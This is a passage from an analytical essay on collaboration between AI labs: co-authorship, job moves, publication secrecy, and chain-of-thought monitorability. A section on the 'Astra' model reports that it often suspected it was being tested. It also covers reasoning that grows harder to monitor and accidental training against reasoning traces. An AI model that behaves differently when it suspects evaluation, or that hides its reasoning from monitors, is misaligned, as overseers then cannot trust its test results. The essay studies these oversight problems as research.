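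OpenAI describes its methods and several of their weaknesses, including cases where the monitor's mistakes caused a difference between the models. It had already introduced some of the tests in the GPT-5.6 card, so Astra's results were not a one-off disclosure. This fully meets the second request, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering result.

Google DeepMind also published scores for two Gemini models, but in a research paper. To meet the second request, it would have to report such results regularly in the safety documents for new models.

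Regulation may explain part of OpenAI's openness. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. The report must cover the company's evaluations and include five random samples from each relevant one. OpenAI has signed the code, but the report goes to a regulator, so the code doesn't fully explain why OpenAI also published its results.

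OpenAI's decision to release Astra is consistent with the third request, which is loosely worded. OpenAI weighed the loss of monitorability against tests in which Astra complied with security and safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and judged the model fit for release. It also extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with outside tools.

The tests of Astra's behaviour are hard to interpret, however. Apollo Research, where two of the 2025 authors had worked, examined Astra before its release. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence about the model's real tendencies in either direction. OpenAI acknowledges that the same problem limits its own tests. Apollo could count these suspicions only because Astra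 wrote them down. If later models write down less of their reasoning, testers will find it harder to tell when a model is behaving well because it has recognised a test.

OpenAI says it will not accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It has not said where the limit is, so this commitment is a weak signal.

### A dispute between co-authors

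Two days before the release, The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with a new design that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) identifies the reported technique as "recurrent depth", in which a model runs information through some of its layers repeatedly before writing anything. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as saying that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

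TNW pointed out that Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed the 2025 paper. But Greenblatt was reacting to a news report and to Astra's apparent ability to solve hard mathematics problems "entirely in its head". Co-writing a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist had apparently given him no inside knowledge of how the company built its next model. That is unsurprising for a position paper with 41 authors, but a count of ties between organisations would still include one between Redwood and OpenAI.

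OpenAI disputes The Information's report, saying that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that this was not intentional (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). OpenAI also says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that changes in design do not explain why Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. This claim is narrower than saying the design had no effect on monitorability. The 2025 paper suggested that a developer who goes ahead with a design whose reasoning people can't monitor should explain the decision in the system card. Whether OpenAI owed readers such an explanation depends on whether The Information was right.

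OpenAI published more evidence in November in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which lists both Pachocki and Korbak as authors. Korbak did the work while at OpenAI but had left before it was published. The team used two rough indicators of monitorability, which were how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes in that reasoning. Some design changes improved the first, as did lower perplexity, which means that a model predicts text better before any further training. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. The team expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

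In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring. By September, the company was investigating why Astra had so much more control.

If the November results hold for other companies' models, labs will lose monitorability through ordinary progress in predicting text, which every lab wants, as well as through risky choices. A lab that held back to keep its models' reasoning readable could fall behind competitors that did not, and the 2025 paper asks developers only to "consider" the matter. Data from several labs would show how general the problem is. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) called on all frontier labs to publish how their models' perplexity relates to what those models can do without written reasoning,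 and named only OpenAI as having done so.

### Training mistakes at Anthropic

It is less clear how far Anthropic has met the three requests. Critics have focused on how it trains its models. One of the 2025 paper's main warnings was that rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself could make it less trustworthy. A forum post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, argues that Anthropic did this several times by mistake. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report appears to cover the problem, since the blogger thezvi's post *Anthropic Risk Report* has a section on reasoning that Anthropic exposed to "grading pressure".

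According to the forum post, Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning for the claims in its risk report, so it had less reason than OpenAI to guard against such mistakes. But misleading reasoning can still hide a model's bad behaviour from the people studying it, and later models trained on the same text may learn to produce misleading reasoning too.

Five Anthropic employees had signed the warning, and four of them had published research on the subject, so the company had the knowledge. If the post is right, that knowledge did not reliably reach the systems that trained its models. Absorptive capacity includes this internal transfer of knowledge, and a joint paper can't supply it, even when the people who understand the danger best help write the paper.

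### A measure that travelled without the labs

By October 2026, researchers outside the frontier labs were using Google DeepMind's measure to improve models. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, worked at the University of Cambridge, the chip company Qualcomm and the Mila institute in Montreal. They trained a model to write reasoning that tells a reader more about its eventual answer. The model writes several pieces of reasoning for the same question, and the reward for each is

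log(probability of the answer after this reasoning) − log(average probability of the answer after all of them)

divided by the length of the answer. Suppose a one-word answer has a probability of 0.6 after the reasoning that led to it, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after three other attempts. The average is 0.2, so the reward is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be 0, since the reasoning would add nothing to what the question already revealed. The method also limits changes in how the model answers after reading a given piece of reasoning, which makes it harder for ordinary words to acquire private meanings.

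In one experiment, the team first trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to reason more briefly, as companies do to save money. Its average monitorability score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training then recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in reasoning length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. So a lab may be able to repair some of the damage, although GPT-OSS 120B is far less capable than Astra.

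Anwar and colleagues, none of whom was at a frontier lab, cite the joint paper and use one OpenAI model to grade another. They take their scoring method from Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had published the full instructions for their grading model, so outsiders could use it. As with sparse autoencoders, the method spread through publication, without co-authorship.

### How much did the joint paper change?

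The 2025 paper suggested four kinds of evaluation, and each now has at least one later example.

| Suggested in July 2025 | Later example |
|---|---|
| Have another model judge how readable the reasoning is | Emmons and colleagues, October 2025 |
| Test what a model can do without written reasoning | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Check whether the reasoning affects the final answer | Anwar and colleagues, October 2026 |
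| Measure how well monitors catch misbehaviour | OpenAI, September 2026 |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both cite the paper, so their staff had it in mind. But some of the people who wrote its suggestions also wrote the later evaluations, and they may have been describing work they already planned to do. The labs had also been studying the subject for months and would probably have built similar tests without the joint paper. The paper more plausibly affected what they published, because it gave employees a public standard to quote when they argued for including an awkward result in a system card.

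One idea did pass from OpenAI to Google DeepMind. Earlier research had mostly asked whether written reasoning was "faithful", meaning that it accurately described a model's internal process. Emmons and colleagues credit Baker's team at OpenAI with arguing that researchers should instead ask whether a monitor can use the reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and they built their measure around that question. Baker and Shah were both senior authors of the joint paper, so they may well have discussed the idea. But Baker's team had published the argument four months before the joint paper, so Google DeepMind could have taken it from that earlier publication.

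### Position papers and outside conveners

"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", another multi-organisation paper, came out in January 2025 with 29 authors. It probably links Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda, one of its authors, was at Google DeepMind when he signed the chain-of-thought paper six months later. Two others, Jack Lindsey and Joshua Batson, co-wrote a study of Claude's internal workings that Anthropic published in 2025. The paper sets out unsolved problems, so it is closer to a position paper than to a joint experiment. Only Nanda and Joseph Bloom signed both this paper and the chain-of-thought paper, so the two did not come from a single circle of friends, as the 2016 paper may have.

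Three of the four well-known papers from 2016 to 2021 were already position papers, as was the one from 2023. Neither of the later papers is therefore evidence that rival labs have turned from joint experiments to position papers. Dan Hendrycks was at Berkeley when he led the 2021 paper, so leadership from outside the labs is not entirely new either.

The kind of outsider may have changed, though. Korbak and Balesni worked for organisations that test several companies' models, much as ARC Evals had before the 2023 paper. Apollo, for instance, could read Astra's written reasoning before the public could use the model. Such testers can bring together researchers from competing labs, but they may know much more than they can put into a joint paper.

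Famous papers are a poor sample for measuring a trend. People write position papers to attract attention, while a joint experiment on a narrow technical question can go almost unnoticed.

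## Researchers who change employers

If one author has changed jobs, a paper can list two rival labs as its authors' employers even if the labs never agreed to work together. Researchers at frontier labs change jobs often, so a count of joint papers partly measures hiring.

### How a job move becomes a joint paper

Sometimes a researcher runs the experiments at one lab, moves to a competitor while the team is writing up the results, and lists the new employer on the title page. Some authors add a footnote saying where they did the work, as Tom Brown did in the 2017 human-preferences paper. The old employer may learn nothing from the new one through such a paper.

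Other authors hold two posts at once and list both, as Owain Evans did on the 2025 chain-of-thought paper. Former colleagues may also keep writing together after one of them leaves. They can learn from each other, but they work together because they once shared an employer, and the two companies may only have given permission.

### What studies of inventors found

Economists have studied whether engineers spread knowledge when they change employers by using patents, which name both the inventors and the company that owns the invention. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) looked at which patents cited important semiconductor inventions, and followed major patent holders from firm to firm. Citations clustered near the original invention only in certain regions, most of all in Silicon Valley, and inventors in those regions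 often moved between local companies. These regions differ from others in many ways, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that moving engineers spread the knowledge.

In *“Cross-Firm” Inventors and Social Networks*, Breschi and Lissoni (2005) tested this more directly with Italian patents. They repeated the 1993 comparison by Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson, using 483 patents that cited another organisation's invention and 483 similar patents that did not. They then removed every pair in which the same inventor appeared on both the original patent and the later one, and after that, pairs whose inventors were linked through a chain of past collaborators.

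| Share from the same city as the original patent | Citing patents | Comparison patents |
|---|---|---|
| All patents | 25.1% | 17.4% |
| Without shared inventors | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Without shared inventors or chains of collaborators | 8.5% | 10.9% |

Excluding shared inventors eliminated the local effect at city level. Inventors who had worked for more than one organisation were citing their own earlier patents, and about 91% of those who had patented for two organisations never changed city. A weaker effect remained at regional level, where 46.1% of citing patents came from the same region as the original patent, compared with 37.8% of comparison patents.

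The whole effect within cities came from the roughly 15% of Italian inventors who had patented for more than one organisation. Breschi and Lissoni couldn't tell which of them had changed jobs and which were consultants or academics working for several companies at once. The sample was also so small that a few busy inventors could sway the results. *Mobility of skilled workers and coinvention networks* (Breschi and Lissoni, 2009), a later study of American inventors in drugs, biotechnology and organic chemistry, again found that the effect of distance was "greatly reduced", but not eliminated, after accounting for movers and their collaborators.

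Knowledge can also flow back to the place a mover has left. *Gone but not forgotten* (Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale, 2006) estimates that people in an inventor's old location cite the inventor's new patents about 50% more often than they would if the inventor had never lived there. *The geography of knowledge spillovers* (Lissoni, 2010) retests this idea and also finds that inventors' networks carry knowledge to their current and former locations.

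A lab that loses a researcher might therefore keep learning from that person through friends. But Agrawal and colleagues measured flows to places rather than to former employers, and found that links between institutions accounted for much of the effect. Two competing labs have fewer such links than two offices of one company, and a researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement has good reason to be careful about what they tell friends at their old lab.

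### Where the authors of "Concrete Problems" went

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) lists OpenAI as the affiliation of only one of its six authors, John Schulman. At least four of the six eventually worked there, and three of those four later worked at Anthropic.

| Author | Employer in June 2016 | Later employers |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | OpenAI from 2016; left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic |
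| Chris Olah | Google Brain | OpenAI; left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic |
| John Schulman | OpenAI | Anthropic from August 2024; Thinking Machines by July 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley, with contract work at OpenAI | OpenAI by 2017; Alignment Research Center by May 2023; US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | Berkeley by 2021 |
| Dan Mané | Google Brain | Not listed on the 2017, 2021, 2023 or 2025 papers |

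*Anthropic*, an organisation chart published by The Information (Palazzolo, 2026), reports that all seven of the company's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020. Caproasia (2026), a financial news site, names the seven, including Tom Brown, who worked on the 2017 human-preferences experiment. Amodei and Jan Leike also worked on that experiment. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021 and to Anthropic in 2024. So half of the six people who signed the experiment's paper for OpenAI and DeepMind later worked at Anthropic. Anthropic did not exist when the paper was written, but it may have gained as much of the team's know-how as either lab that co-wrote it.

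These careers also show why a count should use the employer on the title page rather than an author's current profile. Someone who looked up the 2016 authors at the start of 2022 would have found Amodei and Olah at Anthropic and Schulman at OpenAI. Using those employers would count the paper as a collaboration between OpenAI and Anthropic, which was founded five years after the paper appeared.

### The people who signed in both 2023 and 2025

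Only four people co-wrote both the 2023 paper on extreme risks by Shevlane and colleagues and the 2025 paper on chain of thought by Korbak and colleagues. Allan Dafoe and Mary Phuong were at Google DeepMind both times, and Yoshua Bengio was at the University of Montreal and Mila. Only Daniel Kokotajlo's listed employer changed, from OpenAI to the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the development of AI.

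The 2025 paper lists Kokotajlo under the AI Futures Project and six authors under OpenAI, his former employer, which creates a tie between the two organizations. That tie is not evidence that OpenAI had begun to cooperate with the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly.

A joint paper can also come before a move. Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang signed the 2025 paper while working at two testing organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. All three had since worked at OpenAI, the Associated Press reported in October 2026. Writing with OpenAI staff may have helped them get to know the company, or OpenAI may have wanted to hire people who were already prominent in the subject.

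### How often people move between labs

No research institute appears to publish figures on moves between frontier labs. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, compares countries, so it doesn't show moves between two companies in San Francisco. The available figures come from investors and the press, and none separates safety researchers from other staff.

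OpenAI's engineers are eight times as likely to join Anthropic as Anthropic's are to join OpenAI, according to figures from the investment firm SignalFire cited by Zhong (2026) in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT168. Zhong adds that about 50 researchers and engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic or Meta in the year to August 2026. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) reports that a quarter of the researchers who leave Google DeepMind join Anthropic, though that share could represent few people or many.

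Some of the moves involve very senior people. In one week in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Shazeer had left Google in 2021 to found a chatbot company, and Google spent about $2.7 billion to get him back, according to TMTPost's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). Neither man is known mainly for safety research, but if labs can lose the leaders of their most valuable projects, they can presumably lose safety researchers too.

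The labs have grown so fast that researchers who changed employers are hard to avoid. Palazzolo puts Anthropic's staff at about 3,000 in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023. At least nine in ten of its employees had therefore joined within two and a half years, and most of them must have worked or studied somewhere else shortly before.

### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids nearly all such clauses, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business. Since January 2024, the state has applied the ban even to contracts signed elsewhere. A researcher can therefore leave OpenAI and join Anthropic without a waiting period. Trade secret law still forbids taking confidential code or documents, but researchers keep their sense of which experiments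 tend to fail.

Until 1985, Michigan had a ban on non-compete clauses similar to California's, which legislators then repealed, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compared the state's inventors with those in states that still did not enforce such clauses. After the repeal, Michigan inventors became less likely to change employers, especially those who specialised in narrow technical fields. Many AI safety researchers fit that description, so California's ban probably affects them more than it affects most engineers.

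Google DeepMind is based in London, where courts can enforce a non-compete clause if its terms are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the company had used clauses of up to a year for some of its staff in Britain. If so, researchers in London take their knowledge to rivals later than researchers in California do, and because the field changes quickly, some of it will be out of date by the time they arrive.

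### Movers in the co-authorship network

In *What holds AI safety together?*, authors with several affiliations across their papers make up less than 10% of the network but more than 60% of the authors above the 75th percentile of betweenness. The pattern held at every threshold tested. Most of these people had changed employers in mid-career rather than moved from graduate school to industry or a non-profit.

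The two percentages are consistent only if the top group is smaller than a quarter of the 1,815 authors. A full quarter would be about 454 people, and 60% of those would be 272, but fewer than 182 authors have several affiliations. The top group can therefore contain about 300 people at most, probably because most authors tie at zero. Someone with only one paper in the collection lies on no shortest path between other people, since their co-authors are all linked to each other directly.

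Movers also look more important than they are, because an author normally needs at least two papers to have several affiliations, and anyone with two papers is more likely to connect people than someone with one. A fairer comparison would be between movers and authors who wrote at least two papers for the same employer. Movers would probably still connect more people, because a new job brings new co-authors, but the gap should be smaller. Many of them also moved between a university and a company, so they are weaker evidence of links between rival labs.

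### A correction for movers

Anyone counting ties between labs can check how much the count depends on movers:

1. Choose a window, such as three years.
2. For each tie between labs A and B on a paper, find out whether any of the authors worked at both labs within the window before publication.
3. If so, mark the tie as mover-related.
4. Count the ties again without the marked ones, and publish both totals.

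For example, Jack Clark was the only Anthropic author on the 2023 paper, and he had left OpenAI in 2020 with Anthropic's other founders. That is a gap of three calendar years, so a three-year window marks the tie between OpenAI and Anthropic, but a two-year window doesn't. The table is based on the assumption that no other author had recently worked at two of the three labs. Each pair of authors is weighted by Newman's rule, which gives 1/20 for a paper with 21 authors.

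| Tie | Pairs of authors | Weight | Two-year window | Three-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind–OpenAI | 20 | 1.0 | keep | keep |
| Google DeepMind–Anthropic | 10 | 0.5 | keep | keep |
| OpenAI–Anthropic | 2 | 0.1 | keep | remove |
| Total kept | | | 3 ties, weight 1.6 | 2 ties, weight 1.5 |

The longer window removes a third of the paper's ties between frontier labs but only about 6% of their total weight. The effect of the correction therefore depends heavily on whether one counts the ties or adds up their weights.

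Removing this tie was not clearly right. Kokotajlo, one of the two OpenAI authors, joined the company in 2022, after Clark had left, so the two had never worked there together. A stricter rule would mark a tie only if the mover had overlapped at the old lab with a co-author who stayed. That would require start and end dates for everyone, which are harder to find than a list of past employers.

The rule is also more likely to mark ties on papers with many authors. Suppose every author from either lab has a 10% chance of having worked at the other within the window. A tie with one author on each side has a 19% chance of being marked. The 2025 paper had 11 authors from Google DeepMind and five from Anthropic, and a tie of that size has about an 81% chance. The rule would remove most ties on papers that large, even if nobody's previous job was related to the work.

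For such papers, it would be better to remove only the pairs that include the researcher who moved. Neel Nanda, who signed the 2025 paper for Google DeepMind, had earlier worked at Anthropic. If the window were long enough to include that job, the rule would delete the whole tie between the two labs, which consists of 55 pairs of authors. Removing only the five pairs that include Nanda lowers the weight of the tie from about 1.38 to 1.25, which seems a more sensible adjustment for one person's change of employer.

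One also has to decide whether the window should include jobs taken after publication. In the 2016 paper, the tie between Google and OpenAI passes the test if the window covers only earlier jobs. But Amodei left Google for OpenAI within about ten weeks of publication, so a window that extended three months past publication would mark the tie. He could have been discussing the job while working on the paper, but he could equally have taken it because of the paper.

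Finding out where people worked is laborious. The title pages of earlier papers help, but they miss any lab where a researcher published nothing. Breschi and Lissoni had the same problem with inventors who patented for only one of their employers, and concluded that they were probably underestimating how many inventors had moved. The correction also misses friendships formed elsewhere. Two people who shared an office at Berkeley and then joined different labs may write together for the same reasons as former OpenAI colleagues, but neither has worked at both labs.

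### Are job moves a spillover too?

One could object that this correction discards the best evidence of shared knowledge. A researcher who changes labs brings years of unpublished know-how, probably far more than most people learn from co-signing a position paper. On this view, hiring may be the largest channel through which safety knowledge passes between labs, and a count without movers would miss it.

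The objection is right that excluding co-authorships that result from job moves can miss shared knowledge. The remaining count measures only whether companies cooperate. Two labs could have no joint papers left after the exclusion and still know a great deal about each other's methods, so the totals with and without these co-authorships are both worth publishing.

It's less clear that hiring counts as a spillover in the economic sense, since the new employer pays for what it gets. Suppose a recruit's know-how saves a lab $5 million. If rival offers have raised the recruit's pay by $4 million, the lab gets only $1 million of that benefit for free, and the researcher gets the rest. The lab that funded the original work gets nothing in either case. Breschi and Lissoni raised the related possibility that the Italian inventors they studied carried knowledge from company to company without spreading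 it to anyone else. But they also noted that the inventors always worked with a different team after moving, so their new colleagues had a chance to learn from them.

A researcher who changes employers can move safety knowledge from one lab to another without spreading it. If the only person who understands a testing method leaves, the lab they join becomes safer and the lab they left may become less safe. A published paper or a real joint project leaves both labs with the method.

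Hiring can also look more influential than it is, because labs tend to recruit people whose work they already use. Singh and Agrawal's *Recruiting for Ideas* addresses this by comparing how often firms cited a recruit's earlier patents before and after the move, then making the same comparison for similar patents by people the firms had not hired.

The same design would work for safety papers. One could check whether a lab that hires a researcher begins to cite or build on the papers they published before joining more than it does similar papers by researchers who did not move. Citations in the recruit's own new papers should be counted separately, because if they made up most of the increase, the lab would have gained an expert, but the expert's colleagues might not have learned much.

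## What can still be seen as labs publish less

When a researcher changes employers, a joint paper may appear even though the companies never cooperated. Staff at two labs may also work together in secret and publish nothing, so a count of joint papers would miss their cooperation. There is reasonable evidence that AI companies publish a smaller share of their research than they did around 2020. It is less clear that this applies to safety research, and the change could make joint papers either more or less common.

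### How far publication has fallen

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a general fall in papers on generative AI between 2023 and 2024. The fall was steepest at Google DeepMind, which produced nearly two thirds of the company papers in their dataset under fractional counting. They suggest Google DeepMind may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and that it has changed from a pure research lab into the developer of Google's Gemini models.

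Competition probably doesn't explain the whole decline. The number of papers from Microsoft also fell, as did the numbers from Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which don't sell chatbots. The database may be partly responsible. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, also uses OpenAlex, and puts the share of AI publications with no known country at 39% in 2024, a spike that it says probably reflects changes in the database's coverage. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers by institution, so they would have missed any paper whose affiliations weren't recorded. That could produce a general fall, but it doesn't easily explain why Google DeepMind's output fell most steeply.

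Conference records also show a decline, but it began earlier. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and finds that the share of empirical papers with an industry author has dropped since a peak between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry funded 11% of papers at leading conferences in 2020 and 9% in 2022. The race to sell chatbots can't have started this decline, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of 2022. Companies may have turned to preprints or cut costs.

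Some companies still publish a great deal. According to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), Google and Microsoft have written more papers on foundation models, the large models behind products such as chatbots, than any university. Stanford HAI counted 6.3% more AI publications in 2024 than in 2023. Companies wrote 11.5% of the publications with known affiliations. The total is about 258,000 a year, so it would hardly change if a few frontier labs stopped publishing altogether.

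Most AI start-ups publish little or nothing. In a July 2026 preprint, John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues studied all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, that existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted papers with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. Xu (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, reports that they found 2,077 and that more than half of the companies had none. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers.

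These figures show how little start-ups publish, but not whether they publish less than before. They leave out Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google and so isn't a unicorn. The authorship rule also excludes joint papers led by outsiders. The 2025 chain-of-thought paper has first authors from a government institute and a testing organisation, so it would qualify only if a corresponding author came from a start-up.

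Researchers Xu quotes were not surprised. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas said that AI companies often gain little from disclosing technical advances, whereas drug companies can patent what they publish. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta pointed to Google's 2017 paper on the design behind today's language models. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid Google for it.

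Companies also disclose less about their models. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their largest models. As a result, anyone comparing safety results from two labs has to guess how much of the difference comes from the models.

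### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, and the company held certain papers for six months, according to a summary of the report in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release work that could help competitors or make Gemini look weak beside OpenAI's models. DeepMind defended the changes, saying it was still committed to advancing research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

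An embargo delays papers without reducing the number that eventually appear, so it lowers the annual count only once. If a lab finishes ten papers a month and begins to hold a quarter of them for six months, it publishes 105 papers in the first year instead of 120, and 120 again in the second. The count would stay lower only if managers rejected papers outright or researchers gave up on papers they expected managers to reject.

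The delay could still reduce what rivals learn, since knowledge that arrives late may no longer be useful. For example, if OpenAI had held its 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders for six months, Google DeepMind would have had to wait until December, rather than July, to compare its own version with OpenAI's.

The researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind may have told OpenAI privately, in which case the most useful knowledge reached the company that needed it, or it may have told nobody, leaving OpenAI's users exposed. Neither case would produce a paper, so a count of publications can't distinguish them.

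Google DeepMind still collaborated on safety research after the restrictions. Eleven of its employees signed the chain-of-thought paper three months later, and in December 2025 the company agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas with the UK AI Security Institute and to publish joint reports with it (Google DeepMind, 2025). Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the start-up Iris.ai, had told The Next Web that the restrictions marked "the end of an era of openness and collaboration", which was too sweeping for safety research.

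### Are safety papers exempt?

Labs have some reasons to be more open about safety than about other research. Strauss and colleagues found that research on alignment and testing had grown quickly, even though the number of papers on generative AI overall fell at the end of the period they studied. Companies showed less interest in bias and in harms that appear once a product is in use. Alignment research often makes products better as well as safer, so its growth doesn't prove that companies set commercial considerations aside for safety.

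Researchers can also count what the labs put on their own websites. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI since 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind since 2023. A language model classified each as safety work or not, based on its title. The safety share rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but fell clearly at Anthropic.

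The fall at Anthropic may have little to do with secrecy. The count left out a separate website where Anthropic posts much of its alignment research, and its product teams may have begun to post more on the main site. Comparisons between the labs are even less reliable, because a post on a company's main blog usually has to interest more people than an entry in a list of papers.

Even a perfect count of published papers would not show what fraction of its safety research a lab publishes. Suppose a lab has 100 safety projects and 100 other projects, and publishes 60 of each. If it then becomes more secretive and publishes only 45 safety projects and 15 others, the safety share of its papers rises from 50% to 75%, even though it publishes a quarter fewer safety papers.

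Evidence from inside the labs is mostly anecdotal. According to the same count, some safety researchers at Google DeepMind seemed to find it harder than others to get resources or permission to publish. This account is second-hand, but it fits the Financial Times report better than the idea that safety research is generally exempt from publication limits.

Security is probably one of the more secretive parts of the field. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the published record may contain many attacks and few defences even when companies use good defences. Outsiders can publish an attack because it reveals a flaw, while a company has little reason to describe its protections in equal detail. If two labs compared their protections, neither would probably want to publish a paper about it.

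Other safety research remains public in forms that databases of papers don't cover. Strauss and colleagues included research posts by Anthropic and OpenAI but excluded system cards, while the study of unicorns tracked neither posts nor technical reports. For example, OpenAI's findings on how hard Astra's reasoning was to monitor first appeared in a system card. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Xu that the choice between a blog and a journal matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check its work. That is a sensible way to judge openness, but format matters more when counting co-authorship ties, because a post signed only by a company lists no individual authors to link.

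### How secrecy can raise or lower the joint share

When labs publish less, the number of joint papers can fall while their share of all papers rises, even if the labs cooperate just as often. Suppose several labs carry out 1,000 projects a year, of which 40 are joint. In the first year they publish 60% of both joint and solo projects, so 24 of their 600 papers are joint, or 4%. In the second year they publish only 30% of solo projects but 50% of joint ones, perhaps because they choose joint projects that they expect to be able to publish. Now 20 of their 308 papers are joint, or about 6.5%. The number of joint papers has fallen by a sixth, but their share has risen by more than half.

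Secrecy can also lower the share of published papers that are joint, because a joint paper needs permission from both companies and a solo paper needs it from only one. If the companies decide independently and each cuts its approval rate from 60% to 30%, the proportion of joint papers approved falls from 36% to 9%.

| Projects that the labs publish | Joint papers | Solo papers | Joint share |
|---|---|---|---|
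| 60% of all | 24 | 576 | 4.0% |
| 50% of joint, 30% of solo | 20 | 288 | 6.5% |
| 36% of joint, 60% of solo | 14 | 576 | 2.4% |
| 9% of joint, 30% of solo | 4 | 288 | 1.2% |

Every row starts from the same 40 joint projects. In general,

published joint/solo ratio = true joint/solo ratio × (joint publication rate ÷ solo publication rate)

If labs publish joint and solo projects less often, the joint share of papers stays the same as long as both publication rates fall by the same proportion. If one rate changes relative to the other, the share changes even when cooperation doesn't. Outsiders know neither rate. Suppose someone sees the 20 joint and 288 solo papers in the second row, and knows only that the labs are between half and twice as likely to publish a joint project as a solo one. The true share of joint projects could then be anywhere from about 3% to 12%.

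Real approvals are not independent, since two companies that start a project together have usually discussed what they will publish. Approval rates probably also differ by type of paper, since position papers are easier to approve than joint experiments. If companies become stricter, position papers could make up a larger share of published joint papers, even if the labs run as many joint experiments as before.

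A lab could remove much of this uncertainty, without revealing any results, by publishing how many joint and how many solo safety projects it finished each year and how many of each it released.

### Who may speak to outsiders

Labs have begun to let outside evaluators see research and models that the public can't, and these evaluators might publish what the labs do not. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) then reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators working inside them could reveal trade secrets or take them to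 rivals.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies, which were more qualified than their promises. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept a right to review and sign off new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may disclose when it has made large cuts.

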